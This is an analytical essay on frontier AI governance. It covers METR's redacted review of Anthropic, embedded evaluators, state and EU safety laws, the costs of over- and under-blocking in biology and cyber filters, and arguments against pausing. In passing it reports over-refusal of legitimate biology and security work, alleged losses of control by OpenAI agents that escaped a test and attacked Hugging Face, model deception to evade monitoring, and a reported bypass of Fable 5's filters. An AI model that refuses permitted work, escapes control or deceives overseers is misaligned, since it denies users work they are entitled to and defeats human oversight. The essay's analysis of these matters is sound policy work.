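Some at METR thought its report had direct consequences for Anthropic's policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the AI-research threshold. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic told investors, based on a forecast, that it had crossed the threshold. METR's findings may have contributed, since Anthropic received the full report before publication, but the company's filings were already moving in that direction.

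#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions, but it wrote that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

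METR had secured the right beforehand to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The rights didn't require Anthropic to reveal any secrets, and without them readers might have assumed the public report included all the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he justified them by saying that an account of exactly what is speeding up the company's research would be commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He wrote that Anthropic is still weighing the decision and will publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress.

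The safety reason is serious, because publishing a research method that had doubled one company's speed could speed up all the others. Letting reviewers hold such material also carries risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But the two reasons support removing the same passages, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed less if it had cared only about safety. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of how much research had accelerated, and it's harder to see how a rival would use those estimates. McCandlish also has a stake in the matter. He is again Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a post he had handed over in 2024, so he is one of the people who judge whether the company's risk reports are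 too heavily redacted for the public to assess.

Anthropic could have allowed more checking without revealing its secrets publicly, for instance by letting a second organisation read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. The second organisation might well have reached a different conclusion, because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

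### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. He named METR as a suitable candidate, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This may matter as much as the computer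 access, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes three levels of evaluator. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level so far.

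The new terms on redaction are much better for METR than those for its November report. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may also describe what it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. "What is speeding up our research" doesn't obviously belong in any of those categories, unless the answer lies in a model's architecture. McCandlish says the November study began well before the embedding and is separate from it. If METR writes about acceleration again under the new terms, its report will show whether Anthropic has really given up the power it used in November or will interpret the categories broadly.

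Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. Six people at an AI company, he says, will struggle even to read everything they're allowed to see. He welcomes the access but would treat the findings as pilot results. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will follow.

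Krell is right about the numbers. Bank examiners also work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR can only publish. Even so, embedding removes a weakness of reviews that start from a finished risk report, where the company has already chosen the evidence. A reviewer inside the company can find evidence that the report left out.

OpenAI has promised something similar to METR's arrangement at Anthropic. It let outsiders in for a three-week exercise on its monitoring, but that was a specific task with a much narrower scope. Google and Meta are among the six companies that have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, but the agreement doesn't commit them to embedding anyone.

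### How independent the reviewers are

METR is funded by donations and doesn't depend on Anthropic for income. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also accepts free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models) from the developers it works with, and uses them for research, engineering and evaluations. It used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data for the November study. Their value is presumably small compared with $71 million.

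Reviewers depend even more on companies for access. METR is influential because companies let it see things that others can't, and they can withdraw that access. A reviewer in that position might soften a criticism without being asked, and the public couldn't tell. Companies also choose whom to invite. If Anthropic avoided a reviewer it expected to be hostile, that reviewer would have no report in which to say so.

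METR's record at Anthropic is fairly reassuring about whether outside reviewers can criticize a developer and keep their access. In May, METR said that Anthropic hadn't supported its conclusion on automated research, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than ever. In November, METR said that the company's public report understated the acceleration and left out most of the best evidence. However, these examples all involve a company that has made openness to outside review part of its reputation, and it might react less calmly to a finding that threatened a major release.

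Personal ties are harder to assess, because the field is small. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations, and says she was one of the company's most openly critical employees. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quoted Ajeya Cotra, then a senior programme officer for AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which was also Transformer's main funder. The same few organisations employ, fund and report on the people who do this work. A former employee of a developer may know exactly where to look for problems, but may also share the developer's assumptions about which problems are important.

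Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules cover the clearest cases. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers shouldn't come from a team whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it.

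The rules don't cover ties to donors, former employers or friends. METR would still qualify as a reviewer if a major Anthropic shareholder donated to it. A former Anthropic employee who had sold their shares would also qualify. Banning all such ties might exclude everyone with the necessary expertise, but reviewers could easily disclose them in each review.

METR also has an intellectual stake, since it proposed this kind of framework and might be slow to conclude that the approach doesn't work. More reviewers with different backgrounds would help with both this and the dependence on access, but at present there are too few. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money METR has raised. The shortage gives METR some leverage, because a company that shut it out would have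 trouble finding a replacement whose approval meant as much. But when Anthropic removes METR's evidence from a report, the shortage also means hardly anyone else can reconstruct it.

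## When law takes up a framework the developer wrote

Governments, unlike outside reviewers, can punish a company for breaking a promise, but legislators know no better than the companies which tests and thresholds a good rule should name. California, New York and Illinois therefore rely on the developers' own frameworks. Their laws list the subjects a framework must cover, require the company to write and publish one, and let the state fine a company that doesn't follow it.

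American regulators have long treated privacy policies in much the same way, by penalising companies for breaking promises that no general law required them to make. The weakness of this approach is that a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A developer that promises to test its best model every three months breaks the law if it is a month late, while one that promises to test it "periodically" can probably wait a year.

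### Three state laws and a European code

The table draws on the texts of three state laws: *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). The last column covers the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act.

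| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What it must contain | Ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities |
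| Check on the content | Whether it covers the subjects | The same, and a state office can add rules | Yearly independent audit of compliance | The EU's AI Office can judge whether it is adequate |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

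The state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI or Anthropic does. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A chemical attack that killed or seriously injured 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California but fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

The legal definition is narrow in other ways. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without human supervision, or evades control. The definition excludes election manipulation. It also excludes AI research that becomes too fast for people to follow, unless that research creates a risk of one of those incidents.

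### How far each text judges the content

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A developer would break the law by leaving out internal use, but not by setting a foolish threshold. It can change its framework before explaining why, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic published the change and a reason for it.

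New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, which gives the state some basis for rejecting vague descriptions. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. But legislators weakened the act before it took effect. An amendment signed in March 2026 lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

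Illinois took most of California's wording and became the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also assesses whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority, which could reveal that they are only an advisory group that management can ignore.

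An auditor who finds that a developer has followed a weak framework must still report that it complied. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer need only give the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

The European Code regulates the content of frameworks much more closely. It requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a company takes a legal risk if it promises much less than its competitors do. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Each company still writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but it has to justify them to the AI Office. The office also receives the framework and a report on each model before release, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

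Some details of the Code don't fit well with Anthropic's past practice. Signatories' security goals must account for insiders, although the Code doesn't specify how sophisticated these insiders might be. The Code also presumes that a company has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't run research or product development. Anthropic's chief science officer probably wouldn't have met that condition when he was also its Responsible Scaling Officer.

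Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Anthropic would not let METR publish its predictions for future models, but the AI Office can ask for the reasoning behind such an estimate without making it public.

Signing the Code is voluntary. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but it must still obey the AI Act, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means.

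The Code may also make frameworks more alike. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework with a key showing which parts come from the Code or the Act. The sample saves a small developer a lot of work, but a company can fill in every heading without thinking much about its own models.

### Whether enforceable promises shrink

A company that can be sued over its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. So far there is little evidence that these laws have had that effect. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave competition as the reason. Google DeepMind had turned commitments into recommendations in February 2025, before California passed SB 53. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement. The bill could have influenced that change, but nothing shows that it did.

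The American fines are probably too small to explain much of developers' behavior. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum European fine for the same company is €15 million. A lawsuit could still hurt a company in other ways, for example by bringing internal emails into court.

Developers can also keep their ambitious promises in one document and write another for the law, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company will meet its legal duties in other documents. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it described the older policy as voluntary and said that policy might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

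Anthropic said its compliance framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the compliance framework is broader on that subject.

SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries can cover weapons risks, which don't trigger Anthropic's own 30-day rule for reporting on internal models. The state keeps the summaries confidential, but Anthropic must publish the analyses its rule requires.

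The law doesn't require a compliance framework to include Anthropic's threshold for AI research, its conditional duty to delay development, or its trust's power over the choice of outside reviewers. If Anthropic broke one of those promises, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy.

It isn't clear that this argument would succeed. SB 53 defines a framework, whatever its title, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". California's attorney general could say that much of the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition. Anthropic could answer that it has published the one framework the law requires.

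Even if Anthropic won that point, SB 53 would still ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic might therefore be free to abandon a voluntary promise, but not to claim that it was still keeping it.

A decent reason for having two documents is that if every plan in the Responsible Scaling Policy became legally binding, Anthropic's lawyers would probably delete the more ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company intends. But people may assume that the policy, which is better known, is the one a court can enforce. Anthropic could prevent this by marking each promise in its policy that also appears in the compliance framework.

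### Complaints and enforcement so far

California has provided the first tests because the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework links that level to safeguards against misalignment during internal use. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this ability in tests. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with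 the law.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but a company shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in rules it wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write them clearly. The Midas Project also can't press its claim in court, because only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

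California has since sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged losses of control, 80 incidents in all. SB 53's reporting rule fits such incidents poorly. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents that break out of a cybersecurity test and injure nobody may not fall into either category.

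SB 53 also lets the state sue a developer for breaking its own framework. In the Hugging Face case, a court would have to decide whether a cybersecurity evaluation counts as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's framework leaves this unclear. Even if all 80 incidents were separate violations of SB 53, the maximum fine would be $80 million.

### What federal pre-emption would remove

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. The White House proposed using this power on state AI laws in its 2026 policy framework, which also opposes creating new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected it in July. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal bill from the office of Rep. Obernolte, also addresses catastrophic risks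 from AI models.

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies shouldn't have to follow a different rule in every state, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to be a national standard in practice. That view is more convincing for frameworks, because a company can cover the same ten subjects in one document for all three states. The laws differ more on audits and on incident reports, which New York and Illinois require within 72 hours.

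A federal law could settle those differences without abolishing the duties. Illinois already lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's law, if that standard also requires independent audits. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reporting. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American law would no longer specifically require a developer to publish a framework or follow it.

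The current federal arrangements are voluntary. According to Newsday (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. The framework behind that order was not public in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking President Trump to release it.

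On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble the Illinois law, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that never hired an auditor would face no fine under it. A signatory that falsely claimed to be following the accord might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, though pre-emption could remove that protection too.

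## Too cautious or too permissive: the two kinds of error

Laws and outside reviews can push a developer towards stricter rules, but stricter rules aren't always better. A rule is too cautious if it blocks uses worth more than their expected harm, and too permissive if it allows uses worth less than that. Because a rule applies to many different uses, the same rule can be too cautious for some and too permissive for others.

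### Where society should draw the line

A developer rarely knows what a particular user intends. Let *p* be the chance that a use is harmful, *B* the benefit if it is harmless, and *H* the harm if it isn't. On average, allowing the use is worth *(1 − p)B − pH*. Society should allow it when this is positive, or equivalently when *p/(1 − p)* is below *B/H*. When *p* is small, this is roughly the same as *p* being below *B/H*.

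Only the difference the model makes counts towards *B* and *H*. If a user could get equally good help from a textbook or a rival's chatbot, blocking the request prevents little harm and deprives the user of little benefit.

Suppose a harmless use is worth $10 and a harmful one does $1,000,000 of damage. The cut-off for blocking a type of request is then a harm rate of about 1 in 100,000. If one in 10,000 requests of some type is harmful, answering 10,000 of them would produce about $100,000 in benefits and $1,000,000 in damage, so the developer should block all of them, even though 9,999 of the 10,000 users meant no harm.

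Over-blocking (refusing or filtering harmless requests in order to stop harmful ones) doesn't by itself show that a rule is too cautious. A filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, doesn't measure how much those requests were worth or how much damage the filter prevented.

### Where the developer will draw it

A developer receives only a share *b* of its model's benefit and bears only a share *h* of the harm. If it considers only its own interests, it will allow a use when *p/(1 − p)* is below *bB/hH*, which is society's cut-off multiplied by *b/h*. The developer is therefore too permissive when *b* exceeds *h* and too cautious when *h* exceeds *b*.

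The table continues the invented example with two developers.

| | Gain from a harmless use | Loss from a harmful use | Approximate cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Developer with *b* = 10%, *h* = 1% | $1 | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developer with *b* = 5%, *h* = 50% | $0.50 | $500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a use has a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm, society expects to gain about $10 and lose $20, so the developer should block it. The first developer allows it because it expects to gain $1 and lose only 20 cents. If the chance of harm is 1 in 500,000, society expects to gain $10 and lose $2, so the developer should allow the use. The second developer blocks it because it expects to gain 50 cents and lose $1.

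A company that bears only 1% of the harm still has the right cut-off if it also captures only 1% of the benefit. But it has little reason to pay for a filter that sorts requests better, because it would receive only 1% of what the improvement is worth. (Competition, revenue and reputation largely determine *b* and *h*, and the next section deals with them.)

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula for biological weapons. If one expert's estimate of *H* is ten times another's, their cut-offs will differ tenfold, so they can disagree about a filter even if they agree on everything it does.

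### Harmless requests that models refuse

The best-documented case of over-blocking is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. When its filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that the filters were "stricter than would be ideal" and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

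Security specialists soon complained. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected anything remotely related to security, even reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche found that the words "write secure code" triggered the filters. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief interpreted the 5% as a false-positive rate and reported many more false alarms than that in routine defensive work. Both could be right, because the 5% is a share of all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security or biology. A specialist could trigger the filters repeatedly without raising the average much.

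Exam questions are among the most harmless requests, but the safeguards also lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. This "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and says it blocks a large fraction of the second-safest group, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find.

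At first, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter, introduced on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

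Judged one request at a time, the June filter was plainly too cautious, since someone asking about a blood test is very unlikely to be building a weapon. But Anthropic didn't have the August filter in June. It says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, which would have kept it from everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The people the filter blocked also lost less because they still got answers from the older model. If no better filter was available, the broad one may have been the right choice for a couple of months, though that defence gets weaker the longer a company keeps such a filter.

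#### Comparing models

Several research groups have tested for both kinds of error together. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts that 15 specialists wrote for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A model should refuse 398 of these prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts these two refused were close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as general questions about bioweapons, so the figures exaggerate how often they would refuse ordinary biology questions.

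Biologists who give AI agents real work report a bigger problem with over-blocking. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 tasks adapted from published research, and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. Agents are more vulnerable to over-blocking than chatbots because one refusal can end a task with many steps. Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, said in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering was "one of frustration".

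Each benchmark reflects its creators' view of what models should refuse. SecureBio wants models to refuse to give the general public detailed help with some virus-engineering methods that legitimate scientists use. Wintermute and colleagues, who mostly work at two biotechnology companies, took their tasks from the scientific literature and count them as legitimate, though they acknowledge that the tasks aren't perfectly safe. The same refusal could therefore count as correct in one study and as over-blocking in the other. Companies that use AI for biology also benefit from looser filters, and a biosecurity organisation may tend to see more danger.

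### Dangerous requests that models answer

Models differ far more in how often they answer dangerous prompts. In SecureBio's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of these prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. No model with downloadable weights refused even half. Nearly every model answered prompts on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered.

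Some models rarely refuse even openly harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something biological more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Each model received each prompt five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

These results don't measure how much damage the answers could do. SecureBio's graders checked whether a reply contained the kind of information requested, not whether it was accurate or complete. A weak model that answers everything may be little use to an attacker, in which case *H* is small and a permissive rule could be correct. This may be why Anthropic lets its small Claude Haiku 4.5 answer more than half of the dangerous prompts.

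Real cases are harder to find. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes an evening in 2025 when a chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the model before release, when a company should want to find such failures. In September 2026 Anthropic published five case studies of possible biological misuse. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic blocked the accounts only after they had used its models, so its filters must have let some of the work through. The filters also had the eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August.

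### Why one company errs in both directions

A developer can move its cut-off, but it also needs a filter that ranks requests accurately by danger. If the filter ranks them badly, every cut-off produces many errors of both kinds.

Wintermute and colleagues found strong signs that filters are bad at telling hazardous requests from legitimate ones. Besides the 61 legitimate tasks, they wrote 46 that concealed a hazard, such as a request for help producing a protein that could be identified as a toxin only from the attached data file. Models refused between 1% and 62% of these, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Those that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that filters mostly react to words. A filter may stop a scientist who mentions a cobra toxin while designing an antivenom, and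 miss someone who puts a toxin in a file and describes it in neutral language. The researchers deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, so the study probably understates how well filters work against careless attackers.

RefusalBench measures how well a model distinguishes risky tasks from harmless ones, separately from how often it refuses. It gives models sets of three protein-design tasks that are nearly identical except for the target, which may be harmless, borderline or risky. Its score, Youden's J, is the refusal rate for risky targets minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of the risky tasks and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8, while one that refuses everything scores zero.

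Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the risky tasks, so its extra refusals were of harmless ones. But the tasks counted as risky include designing proteins that bind to a toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. A high score shows that a model refuses according to the target's official risk classification, but doesn't show that each refusal did more good than harm.

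A model's ranking also depends on the test. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the tasks in RefusalBench, more than any other model, but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. The studies used different prompts and counted empty replies differently, so neither figure alone is enough to call the model cautious or permissive.

Adjusting a filter's cut-off hardly helps if the filter sorts requests very badly. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a filter that tended to rank requests in the wrong order, so a stricter setting blocked even more of the legitimate work.

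Better safeguards can make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while the share of harmless prompts it answered hardly changed. By July, almost all its refusals came from a filter outside the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer tests its own model, gives similar results for Beam, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. However, every model that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

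A company's errors can also differ between subjects. Anthropic reported very little over-refusal by Fable 5 in the ordinary areas of its usage policy, while it was blocking nearly all biology. It said in the same document that the model's replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects.

Within four days, outsiders criticized Fable 5 as both too cautious and too permissive. While security researchers were complaining about its filters, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past them, according to PBS. On 12 June the government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

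Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its tests were sound, the bypass added almost no danger, and letting such requests through was hardly an error by society's standard. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. After losing its best product for almost three weeks, it had good reason to fear another reported bypass more than annoying programmers somewhat more.

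### Who bears each error

Over-blocking harms users first, and they usually know about it because Anthropic notifies them when a weaker model takes over. SecureBio lists clinicians, students and researchers among the people affected by broad refusals. The burden is heavier for people with few alternatives. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user on OpenAI's forum argues that biology restrictions add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where laboratory supplies and specialised software are already harder to get. This is one person's complaint, but the concern is reasonable. Vetted access helps people who can prove their credentials, which is probably easier for a well-known university than for a small laboratory.

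Patients may be harmed if a filter delays research into their disease, and they are unlikely to find out. If a filter blocks too little, the victims of an attack are also unlikely to know that the attacker used a model. Most of them will never have dealt with the model's developer, so they can't switch to a more careful company.

A developer therefore hears mainly from blocked customers, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to which error does more harm. Anthropic's averages, 5% of sessions and an 85% reduction, can also mislead because they don't show how many blocked requests came from doctors, biologists or security staff. The company keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it could have specialists review a sample of blocked requests and publish the results by field.

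## How competition, revenue and reputation shape what developers write

Rivals, investors, customers, staff, courts and governments largely determine how much a developer gains from its model's benefits and loses from its harms, and they often create conflicting incentives. Rivals have had the most visible effect on the wording of frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite competitors when they qualify their promises.

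### The argument against stopping alone

Since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals do. In its current policy, Anthropic defends this with an argument from three premises:

- The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
- If one developer stops to make its models safer while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
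- The developer that stops loses its ability to do safety research and to advance the public good, for instance by influencing policy.

Anthropic concludes that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

The total risk depends on every developer, but this matters much more for some dangers than for others. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker who wants help with a weapon has an independent 50% chance of getting it from each. The chance that at least one model helps is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one company withdraws its model, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

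Now suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and that each of five companies has a 2% chance of causing a disaster this way. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops. That company has removed nearly all the risk it was creating, because an accident it avoids doesn't move to another developer the way an attacker can.

Anthropic's stopping would raise the total risk of such accidents only if it caused each of the other four companies' risk to rise from 2% to about 2.5%. That could happen if they got richer, hurried more or had less safety research to copy. But Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect, or of the risk the company would remove by stopping.

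If Anthropic paused development, careless developers might set the pace, depending on how close behind they are and how easily customers switch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. If a few months of slightly worse models can do that, a long pause would shift a lot of revenue to rivals, who could spend it on speeding up. But Anthropic also helps set the current pace. Rivals hurry partly because it does, so they might slow down if it paused, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

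Anthropic also exaggerates what a company loses by stopping. Anthropic would keep its existing models, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would pay for a lot of safety research, although the company would miss problems that appear only in more capable models. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Dario Amodei says a company has far more influence on the industry if it is at the frontier. He is probably right about ordinary influence, such as setting an example that others copy. But if a leading developer stopped because it couldn't make its next model safe, that would give legislators a much better reason to act than any essay could, though no leading developer has stopped for long enough to test this.

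Every developer can argue that it shouldn't stop because its competitors won't. If five companies all argue this, each is right about the other four, and none of them stops. The argument can still be true, but it justifies continuing only while the company seeks an agreement with the others. Anthropic says the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

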